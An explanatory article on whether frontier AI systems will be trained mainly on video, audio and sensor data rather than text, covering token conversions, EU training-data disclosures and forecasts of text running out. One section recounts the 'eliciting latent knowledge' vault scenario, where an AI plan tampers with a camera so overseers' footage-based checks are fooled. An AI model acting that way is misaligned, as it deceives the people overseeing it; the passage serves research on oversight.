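# Will future frontier AI systems be trained mainly on non-text data?

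## What is being asked, and why would the answer matter?

Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models of recent years, grew out of large language models, which learn to predict text. As a result, they have learned mostly from writing, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. But much of what happens in the world is never written down. Cameras, microphones and robot sensors capture some of it, and developers already train on these recordings too. Researchers disagree about whether this non-text world data (video, images, sound, sensor readings and records of physical action) will overtake human writing as frontier systems' main training data.

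OpenAI has bet on language. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text intelligence "is going to go to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can). He put Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on "a different branch of the tech tree". OpenAI has dropped video generation as a product and continues the Sora research with robots in mind. The bet doesn't exclude other kinds of data, since OpenAI builds speech and image generation on the same GPT models that handle text.

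Other researchers expect language models alone to fall short of AGI. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* lists Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them. In November 2026, LeCun repeated that training on written data alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) from the Chinese portal 新浪网 (Sina). These researchers want to build what are usually called world models, which predict how a situation will change, often in response to an action. Such models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", according to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026).

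A more practical argument on the same side is that text is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projects that developers will use up the stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University co-authored by LeCun, argues both that text is running short and that it is only "a lossy compression of reality".

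### How a model learns from text and from video

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training, software shows the model the beginning of a passage and has it assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software then looks up which piece really came next and shifts the parameters slightly, so that this piece would have received a higher probability. Then it does the same for the next piece, and so on through trillions of them. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

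loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the piece that really came at position i and p is the probability that the model gave it after reading everything before it. If the model gave the right piece a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave only one in a hundred, the position adds 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains its own answers, and a model that has picked up some chemistry will do better at guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook.

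Further training stages follow pretraining. Brockman says OpenAI's pretraining produces a base model, which then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to a score.

The pieces are called tokens. In text, a token is usually a fragment of a word, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 1,000 tokens make about 800 English words. Video has no words to split, so developers have to make tokens from its frames. Tong and colleagues shrink each frame to 224 by 224 pixels and divide it into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An encoder, a separate neural network already trained to process images, then turns the frame into 256 lists of numbers, one for each square, which are the visual tokens.

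What should the model predict about them? One answer is the frame itself, and Tong and colleagues get there by way of noise. They blend the frame's tokens, z₀, with random noise, ε, in a proportion t that they draw at random between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀

The model receives this blend along with the earlier text and frames, and learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clean frame. After training, it can generate a frame from pure noise in 25 small steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The same model learns text by next-token prediction, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

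The other answer is to predict only a summary. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, a Meta study by Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), a language model reads visual tokens one after another and predicts the encoder's numbers for the next one. The score depends on the angle between the predicted list of numbers and the real one. Because the model doesn't have to generate an image, it can ignore any detail the encoder discarded. This stage of training includes no text, not even captions for the clips.

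### How many tokens is an hour of video?

How much text an image or a second of video counts as depends on the purpose of the count. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the value of an image as training data by taking the geometric mean of two extremes, which is about 30 text tokens. The low extreme was an earlier estimate that an image holds at least as much information as about three text tokens, and the high one was the hundreds of tokens that encoders typically use for an image. They then assumed that a second of video is worth as much as one separate image, or 30 text-token equivalents. Their research group, Epoch AI, later preferred 22 in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*.

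Counting the tokens the model processes gives a much bigger number. At 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, each second of video is 256 tokens. Tong and colleagues use one frame per second, which is also the default rate at which Google's Gemini models process users' videos, according to Google's *Video understanding*.

An hour of video is 108,000 tokens on the first conversion and 921,600 on the second. A transcript of an hour's continuous speech, at 100 to 160 words a minute, would be roughly 7,500 to 12,000 tokens. Neither conversion is wrong. The first, 30 tokens per second, is a rough guess at value, halfway between extremes a factor of 100 apart. The second, 256 tokens per second, is a real count, but it depends on settings that engineers choose differently. Epoch AI cites encoders that use as few as 32 tokens per image and others that use 1,024. The totals in Hwang and colleagues'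 study work out at about 576 tokens per frame, but the study samples only one frame every five seconds, so a second of video comes to about 115 tokens.

### Four meanings of "mainly"

This looseness matters when someone claims that a model learned mainly from video. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 20 trillion tokens of text and 50 million hours of video.

At 256 tokens per second, the 50 million hours of video come to about 46 trillion tokens, or 70% of the model's training total. At 30 text-token equivalents per second, the same video comes to 5.4 trillion, and its share drops to 21% even though the model hasn't changed.

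Measuring by share of training compute, the arithmetic that the chips perform, can change the answer again. If every token takes the same amount of compute to process, video accounts for 70% of the pretraining compute. But if the developer then uses as much compute on reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, all of it in text, as it did on pretraining, video's share of the total falls to 35%.

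New information, meaning what the model could not have learned from its other data, is the hardest of the four measures to quantify. One second of video of a parked car looks much like the next, so another 256 tokens add little. If each image is worth only three text tokens, the low extreme, the 50 million hours amount to about half a trillion tokens, under 3% of the total. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, OpenAI's Sora team concedes that video has less intelligence per bit than text but says there is vastly more of it. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video captures facts about the physical world that are hard to put into language. Even a small amount of information that text lacks could be worth more than another trillion words.

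The last measure is which data gives the system the abilities that make it a frontier one. Suppose the developer repeats the training without the video. The new model writes software and proves theorems as well as before, but is worse at judging how a stack of boxes will fall. If the developer leaves out the text instead, the model judges the boxes well but can do almost nothing else that people wanted it for. By this measure, the system is a language model, even though 70% of its tokens came from video.

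Nobody is likely to repeat a frontier-scale training run just to settle this question, so the evidence has to come from smaller models. In one modest example, Hwang and colleagues took Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that had finished its text training, and trained it on 64.4 billion visual tokens from YouTube clips. They then gave this model and a copy that had skipped the video the same final training on images with text. The model that had seen the video scored 5.1 points higher on average across ten image tests and 2.9 points higher across four video tests. The two scored similarly on text tests, at 48.9 against 48.0. The added stage was pure video, but 64.4 billion tokens is well under 1% of the tens of trillions of text tokens that current language models start from, so describing the whole model as "trained on video" would be badly misleading.

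The two camps also sometimes talk about different measures. Brockman's claim is about ability, while the projection that text will run out is about the supply of tokens, so both could turn out to be right.

### The diamond in the vault

The answer bears on whether people will be able to find out what a model knows, as well as on which data to collect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment about a vault that protects a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system includes a predictor, which takes in the camera feed so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People cannot follow the actions, but they can look at the predicted footage and judge whether the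 diamond seems safe. The developers train a second model to imitate those judgements, and the system searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal gets a good rating, but so does one in which the diamond disappears and a tampered camera still shows it, because the two look the same on screen.

But the predictor's calculations must differ between the two cases. It could hardly forecast the footage correctly over a long, complicated sequence of actions unless something inside it tracked the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. The predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone in the sense that it contains this information and its forecast depends on it. This doesn't require the predictor to be conscious or to be lying. Getting a model to report such information, including what its overseers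 cannot check, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. The natural approach is to train a question-answering component on simple scenes, where people are sure of the truth, and hope that it stays truthful on the hard ones. But on the simple scenes, a component that reports the predictor's own information gives the same answers as one that reports what a human viewer would believe, so the training data cannot distinguish them.

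There is also the problem of translating between a model's ontology, the set of concepts in which it represents the world, and a person's. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in one of a few places: inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor might have no such concept and instead record what is at every position (x, y, z) in space. Translation is easy in this case because both describe the same space, so a short program could search the positions for the diamond and look up which of the person's places it falls in. If the predictor represented the world in a way nobody had thought of, nobody would know how to write that program.

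A model trained on human writing has seen the words "diamond", "stolen" and "fake" in countless sentences. To predict those sentences well, it had to learn a good deal about how people use the words. The Gradient's essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* questions what such models understand, but still says the most shocking result of next-token training is that they reflect "a deeply human-like understanding of the world", which they never observed as people do. The vault's predictor, by contrast, is rewarded for predicting footage correctly, and no step of its training mentions diamonds. It may still form the concept, since diamonds are real objects and tracking them helps it predict the footage, or it may rely on something else.

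Few real models are at either extreme. Tong and colleagues' default encoder, SigLIP 2, learned to process images with the help of language, and Hwang and colleagues use an earlier model from the same family. So even when the clips have no captions, the tokens already reflect some human categories.

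## What are the leading models of 2026 trained on?

For most frontier systems, the best public evidence is a disclosure form required by EU law. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rule, issued the form in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rule took effect in August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until August 2027. Since August 2026, a developer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

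### Three size bands and no proportions

The form has one row each for text, images, audio, video and anything else. In each row, the developer ticks one of three size bands and briefly describes the content. The top band starts at 10 trillion tokens for text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each for audio and video. The developer doesn't have to state what share of the total each row makes up.

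The Commission kept the ranges broad to protect trade secrets. It also intended the summary for readers such as copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point to a recital of the Act under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

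The top text band also no longer separates large models from small ones. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Maynard adds that nobody audits the developers' answers.

No one keeps an official list of the summaries either, so the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has had to search for them. Blankvoort and colleagues had found five by January 2026, and the lab counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026). The lab's running index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, including one for a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. The lab typically gives the big American developers about a C for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness.

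The lab also names 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. They include the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, Google's Gemini Omni and several Gemini Robotics models. These models were presumably trained on a lot of video or sensor data, so the published summaries probably understate how much the industry trains on non-text data. But most such models without summaries are specialised, and the general-purpose flagships are better covered.

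### GPT-6 Astra and video that arrives as words

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026), OpenAI selected the top band for all four kinds of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI says the figures also apply to later releases of the model.

At least some of the million hours of video, and perhaps most of it, reached GPT-6 Astra as text. OpenAI describes the video as "represented in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata". Later in the same form, it mentions audiovisual content used through captions, transcripts, metadata "or related text representations", without the words "in part".

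A transcript keeps what people say in a clip and drops everything the camera recorded. A caption keeps a little of the scene, but only what a person or another model put into words. Transcripts of a million hours of continuous speech would come to only about 0.01 trillion tokens, a thousandth of the 10 trillion at which the top text band starts. The same million hours would come to 0.92 trillion tokens if turned into frames at 256 tokens a second, but the developer could tick the same box in both cases.

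OpenAI also says it designed the corpus for "a text-output model with multimodal understanding capabilities". Such a model can still learn from real frames, commonly by reading them and then predicting the words that go with them, such as an answer to a question about the scene. The frames then count towards the tokens the model processed, but only the words count towards the loss used to adjust it. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-6 Astra was ever trained to predict the frames themselves.

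### Claude Opus 5, with no video at all

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, Anthropic ticked the same top bands as OpenAI for text and images but entered "Not applicable" for video and audio.

Recorded speech may still have contributed, because Anthropic lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data (training data generated by AI models). It doesn't say what those models transcribed, but their output would be writing and so would belong in the text row. We can't tell from the two forms how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data really differs. If OpenAI used most of its video as transcripts, the two companies may have done fairly similar things and described them differently.

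### What the minimum figures add up to

The bands are enough to calculate the minimum, which the table below shows for GPT-6 Astra, counting each image and each second of video as either 30 or 256 tokens. For audio, one published rate is 6.25 tokens a second, from the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba.

| GPT-6 Astra's data | Start of the top band | Low conversion (trillion tokens) | High conversion (trillion tokens) |
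|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens | 10 | 10 |
| Images | 1 billion | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Audio | 1 million hours | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Video | 1 million hours | 0.11 | 0.92 |

On these figures, non-text data would make up between 1.6% and 11% of the total. GPT-6 Astra may well have learned overwhelmingly from text, but the table can't establish that, because every number in it is a lower bound and the true share of non-text data could be higher or lower.

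Developers can tick the same boxes on the form even if video makes up very different shares of their combined text and video tokens. Suppose one developer has 40 trillion text tokens and 1.1 million hours of video, counted at 30 tokens per second. Video is then 0.3% of the total. If another has 12 trillion text tokens and 100 million hours of video, all converted to frames at 256 tokens per second, video is 88%. Both would tick "more than 10 trillion tokens" and "more than 1 million hours". At the higher conversion rate, video overtakes 10 trillion text tokens at about 11 million hours, but the form has no separate band for that much video.

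### Google, Meta and the Chinese developers

Google's approach to video differs from OpenAI's. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, describes video data as sequences of image frames that may come with audio, including performances, clips and video effects. That description doesn't mention transcripts or captions, which suggests that Gemini trains on the footage itself. Google uses the same description for Gemma 4, its family of models with downloadable weights.

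Google hasn't said how much video it used relative to text. Its entry in the *Google Transparency Report*, compiled by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the same kinds of data and gives "security reasons" for withholding further details. The AI Accountability Lab complains that Google files one document for a whole family of models, even when it trained the models in significantly different ways. The Gemini 3 Pro summary covers image generators and a live conversation model as well as the main chatbot models, so it is hard to know which of them Google trained on the video.

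Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark doesn't follow the form's units and counts everything in tokens: more than 10 trillion of text, more than 10 trillion of images and video together, and more than 10 trillion of audio. Taken at face value, these figures add up to at least 20 trillion non-text tokens, twice the minimum for text. No other general-purpose flagship's disclosure leans so far towards non-text data. But it doesn't establish that most of the data was non-text, because Meta could have used 30 or 40 trillion tokens of text.

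The figures are also open to some doubt. Ten trillion visual tokens, at 256 a second, would be about 11 million hours of video, which is plausible for the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. But 10 trillion audio tokens at Qwen's rate would be more than 440 million hours of sound, on top of the sound in the videos, which the form counts separately. Meta may use many more tokens per second of audio, or it may have that much audio. It also described the content of all three rows in identical words, so someone may have filled in the text row and copied it into the other two. Muse Spark takes in text, images and speech but produces only text, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

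ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has published a summary for Seed 2.0 Pro, which the AI Accountability Lab graded C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. ByteDance says on its research site that another model in the series, Seed 2.0 Lite, has natively handled video, images, audio and text since an upgrade in April. But the inputs a model accepts are weak evidence about its training mix, because a fairly small amount of video may be enough to teach a language model to accept clips.

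DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists text as the only modality in its documentation for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026). It pretrained both versions of the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts the larger version at 33 trillion and reports that the team concentrated on multilingual data, scientific papers, technical reports and records of agents at work. DeepSeek doesn't name its datasets, but there is no sign that they include images or video. Its total also shows that a current text corpus can far exceed 10 trillion tokens.

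### Exact shares from Qwen, and a partial answer from Kimi

Technical reports sometimes include details that the EU form leaves out. The Qwen team reports how much of each kind of data it used in the main training stage of Qwen3.5-Omni, a model that takes in text, images, sound and video and replies in text or speech. The team gives the total as approximately 4 trillion tokens, and the listed amounts add up to 4.29 trillion.

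| Data in Qwen3.5-Omni's main stage | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.92 | 21% |
| Audio | 1.99 | 46% |
| Images | 0.95 | 22% |
| Video without sound | 0.14 | 3% |
| Video with sound | 0.29 | 7% |

A developer has reported that one training stage of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters was 79% non-text. If that were the only stage, the model would clearly have been trained mainly on non-text data.

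The 79% figure covers only this stage, which started from the parameters of Qwen3.5, a model that had already been through its own pretraining. If Qwen3.5 had trained on 32 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V4, and all of them were text, the non-text share across both rounds of training would be about 9%. The true share would be somewhat higher for the same total, since Qwen3.5 can process images and so must have trained on some. Whether the model was trained mostly on non-text data therefore depends on whether the earlier pretraining is counted.

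The kind of non-text data also matters, because a model trained on speech still learns mostly human words and categories. Audio is by far the largest share of Qwen3.5-Omni's training data, and much of it is probably people talking, since the model recognises speech in 113 languages and dialects. Video, with or without sound, makes up only 10%.

Nearly all of the "over 100 million hours of audio-visual content" in the Qwen team's headline figure must be audio. At 256 tokens a second, 100 million hours of video would be 92 trillion tokens, more than twenty times the size of the entire stage. The stage's 1.99 trillion audio tokens work out at about 88 million hours. Its video, at 256 tokens a second, would come to less than half a million hours, too little to reach the top band on the EU form.

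The Qwen team found that, after pretraining, Qwen3.5-Omni answered spoken questions noticeably worse than the same questions in writing. To narrow the gap, they had it answer the written version and then trained it to give that answer to the spoken one. The largest Qwen3.5-Omni scored within three points of the corresponding Qwen3.5 model on 13 of 14 text tests, usually slightly below it. The trillions of extra sound and image tokens let the model handle new kinds of input but didn't make it better at text.

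Moonshot AI, also in China, has published less detail. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the company further trained its language model Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data. That total doesn't separate the two, but text probably made up the larger share, because the team says that, for a fixed number of tokens, adding visual data early and in a lower proportion gave better results. If visual data made up a tenth of the mix, for instance, it would account for 1.5 trillion tokens. The 15 trillion tokens don't include Kimi K2's original text training.

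### Which meaning of "mainly" can this settle?

The disclosures are most useful for estimating what share of training tokens was text, and they settle a few cases. DeepSeek-V4 is a text model by any measure. Claude Opus 5's training data included no video or audio, and at 256 tokens per image, it would have needed 39 billion images just to match the minimum token count for its text. That seems unlikely, though Anthropic's form doesn't rule it out. For GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, the published figures are compatible with either a text or a non-text majority.

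The forms don't report training compute. Anthropic, for example, lists the prompts it used in reinforcement learning in the same rows as its other data, even though a few thousand prompts can take a great deal of computing time if the model makes many long attempts at each. The forms also don't measure how much new information the data contains, so an hour of video of a parked car counts the same as an hour of video of surgery.

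Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5, its flagship of July 2026, without any video or audio, so a developer can evidently reach the frontier without them. Video might still have made the model better at some things, and the more than one billion images in its training data may have contributed a good deal.

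## Is human text running out, and what could replace it?

In the forecast people usually quote, published in 2024, Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would use up that stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

Running out of human text means that a single training run would use all the usable text there is. Developers could still train the next model on the same text, but they would lose the easiest way to improve it, which is to use more text than they did for the last one.

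### How Epoch AI counted the web

The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues starts from Google's index because nobody has a list of every web page. They measured what share of pages in a large sample contained certain words, then checked how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google finds 250 million pages that contain it, the index must hold about 250 billion pages, which was their middle estimate (95% interval: 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. After they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their middle estimate was 510 trillion.

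Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. They then adjusted their estimate upwards because models can benefit from training on the same text more than once. An earlier study had suggested that repetition could stretch a dataset by a factor of 3 to 15, but they capped this at 5 because going higher would take a wasteful number of passes. As a rough check, 510 trillion × 20% × 3 is about 300 trillion, so the famous figure represents roughly 100 trillion different tokens, each counted about three times.

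In an earlier version of the forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out in about 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than the curated collections, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. They also found that several passes over the same text do little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. The estimate grew about thirtyfold in under two years, almost entirely because researchers learned more about how to use text, and further discoveries could change it again.

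### What 300 trillion tokens could train

Two rules of thumb turn the stock into a size of model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute C for a model with N parameters and D tokens is roughly 6ND. And for a given amount of compute, a model does best with about 20 tokens per parameter. For 300 trillion tokens, that gives

N = D / 20 = 15 trillion parameters

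C ≈ 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations

Epoch AI's own figure is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Under these scaling rules, compute rises with the square of the data, so a third more text takes nearly twice the compute.

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a little under a fiftieth of 2.7 × 10²⁸. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach that higher figure around the beginning of 2028.

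Developers often train smaller models on more text than the 20-token rule prescribes, though, because smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users. This practice is called overtraining. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 214 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with only 3 trillion parameters, and training it would take 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about eleven times as many as Grok 4 took. Epoch AI expected the stock to run out by 2027 with this much overtraining, and by 2025 with an extreme 2,000 tokens per parameter.

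There is no public sign that any developer has reached that point. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion two years later. This growth of about 50% a year is far below the 2.7-fold annual growth Epoch AI had measured, and 33 trillion is only a ninth of the estimated stock. However, DeepSeek may not be typical, and the big American developers disclose only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens.

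A lack of chips may have held developers back more than a lack of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in ever-larger pretraining runs to a chip shortage and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

Elon Musk has nevertheless claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data" (both cited in OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*). Taken literally, these statements are hard to reconcile with a corpus of 33 trillion tokens. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the narrower, more plausible claim that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the sources that can improve a strong system. For example, a model that already programs well won't learn much from another ten thousand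 beginners' tutorials.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that human text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole won't, because developers can also train on synthetic data, images, sound and video.

### The reserve of video

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that the internet holds images equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and video equivalent to 1,350 trillion, compared with 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. They concluded that video wouldn't change their forecast much.

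But the figure of 1,350 trillion tokens doesn't follow from the paper's stated inputs. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or roughly 9.5 trillion seconds in ten years. Scaling up by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic gives 135 trillion seconds for the whole internet. At the paper's stated 30 tokens per second, that would be about 4,050 trillion tokens, three times the printed figure. The printed figure fits a rate of 10 tokens per second.

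Epoch AI has also published a much lower estimate, based on 10 trillion seconds of online video at 22 tokens per second. The table shows how much the estimates vary with their inputs.

| Seconds of online video | At 22 tokens per second | At 30 | At 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 220 trillion tokens | 300 trillion | 2,560 trillion |
| 135 trillion | 2,970 trillion tokens | 4,050 trillion | 34,560 trillion |

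Counting 256 tokens per second instead of 30 makes the reserve 8.5 times as large without adding any clips. Even the printed 1,350 trillion would become about 11,500 trillion. Across the table, the reserve ranges from less than half of the indexed web's text to 68 times as much. Epoch AI's own conclusions also differ. The analysis with the lower estimate concludes that images, audio and video could plausibly triple the available data, while *AI in 2030* allows for a tenfold increase or more.

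New video is much easier to produce than new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if the 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 all recorded continuously for a year, they would capture over a thousand times the internet's current stock of video. To get 70 trillion new words a year, a developer would have to hire 10 million people to type eight hours a day, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

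Speech in the video can also be transcribed. If people talked throughout all 10 trillion seconds, the transcripts would contain between 20 and 33 trillion tokens, so they would add at most about as much text as DeepSeek-V4 trained on.

### From scarce text to mostly video

Even if all this video is available and useful, it would relieve a shortage of text only if it made up a very large share of the training data. According to Epoch AI, image data made up 10% to 40% of the training data of models that learn from several kinds of data in 2024. If the amount of text is fixed and other data makes up a share s of the total, the total is 1/(1 − s) times the size of the text alone. A 40% share therefore gives a developer 1.67 times as much data, and getting ten times as much requires a 90% share.

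Compute is growing fivefold a year, and the optimal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so a compute-optimal developer needs about 2.2 times as much data each year. The 40% mix would cover about eight months of that growth in data needs, and the 90% mix nearly three years.

So a shortage of human text would lead to models trained mostly on non-text data if two other things are true. First, training on extra video tokens must improve a general-purpose model in useful ways, which experiments can test. Second, developers must have no cheaper way to make up for the shortage, but they have several.

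### Reading the same text again

The cheapest way to make up for a shortage of new text is to repeat existing text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which training on the same text up to about four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text. Further passes still helped noticeably up to about 16, but after 40 they added nothing.

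*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) sets out the simplest formula for this decline. The k-th pass over n tokens is worth nδᵏ⁻¹ fresh tokens, where δ is a number below 1. Adding up K passes gives

effective data = n(1 − δᴷ) / (1 − δ)

which can never exceed n/(1 − δ). If δ were 0.8, four passes over 100 trillion tokens would be worth 295 trillion fresh ones, and no number of passes would be worth more than 500 trillion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses a ceiling of this kind as well. Epoch AI's 300 trillion already includes the benefit of repetition, so it would be a mistake to add it a second time.

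*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found in experiments that after enough passes over the same text, a model's loss on unseen text began to rise. This is overfitting, in which the model keeps improving on the passages it has read while getting worse at predicting other text.

There are ways to delay running out of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe of more passes over the data and bigger models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual setting. With this change, bigger models were reliably better, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43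 for an infinitely large model.

Next they trained several separate models of 300 million parameters from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Averaging just three models brought the loss below 3.43, and with settings chosen for averaging, the trend pointed to 3.27. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of averaging more and bigger models. Users wouldn't have to run all of these models, because a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

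The baseline in that comparison already repeats its text, so the fivefold saving would add to the repetition that Epoch AI's estimate of the stock already allows for. If the amount of text used in training grows 2.2-fold a year, the saving would delay running out by about two years. But DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 165,000 times as much text as the main experiments used, and Kim and colleagues can only extrapolate to that scale. Their most practical result comes from extra training in mathematics, where averaged models that used 4 billion tokens beat the usual method with 73 billion.

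### Bigger models on the same text

Simply making the model larger has a limit, which is easy to see in the usual scaling law. In the form that *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives, the loss is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Increasing N shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the third.

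At the compute-optimal size the two penalties are about equal, so even an infinitely large model would only halve the removable loss. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that when data is plentiful, this loss is proportional to C⁻⁰·¹⁵, where C is compute, so halving it normally takes about 100 times the compute. This is consistent with their result that, with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could add the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. Getting there would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute, and progress would continue for another three to six years, slowing until it levelled off.

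### Better filters and private text

Filtering already accounts for a fivefold increase in Epoch AI's estimate, so much of its benefit has been realized. Filtering also leaves less text, which means more repetition in large training runs. A small run can benefit from using only the best text, but a very large one would have to repeat that text so many times that new text of lower quality would help more. Villalobos and colleagues expect only modest gains from better data selection.

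Social media and other closed platforms are estimated to hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of private text, and messaging apps about as much again. Even using all of it along with the web, about 3 quadrillion tokens in total, would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand is growing so fast. Developers probably won't get much of the private text, because using private messages would be a grave breach of privacy and rival companies each hold part of the supply.

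OpenMined, which has an interest in the matter because it promotes networks for sharing private data, estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data. That total includes every kind of file, so it is weak evidence of how much text is left. OpenMined also reports that ChatGPT's users send about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt were 50 tokens long, users would send the developer about 46 trillion tokens of new human writing a year.

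### Text that models write

A developer can also have one model write training text for the next. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year.

The standard worry is model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 research in which models trained on earlier models' output, generation after generation, produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. The basic mechanism is sampling. If an unusual expression occurs in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the expression. In that case, the successor never sees it and can't pass it on. Over many rounds, rare words, facts and styles drop out.

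A developer can instead keep human text in the mix, so that the unusual expression comes back in every round. Villalobos and colleagues list several studies in which such mixtures, or more varied data, reduced the problem. The developer can also have the model rewrite an existing web page instead of inventing one, so that the facts still come from a person. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* cites work from 2024 that used rephrased web text instead of repeating the same text.

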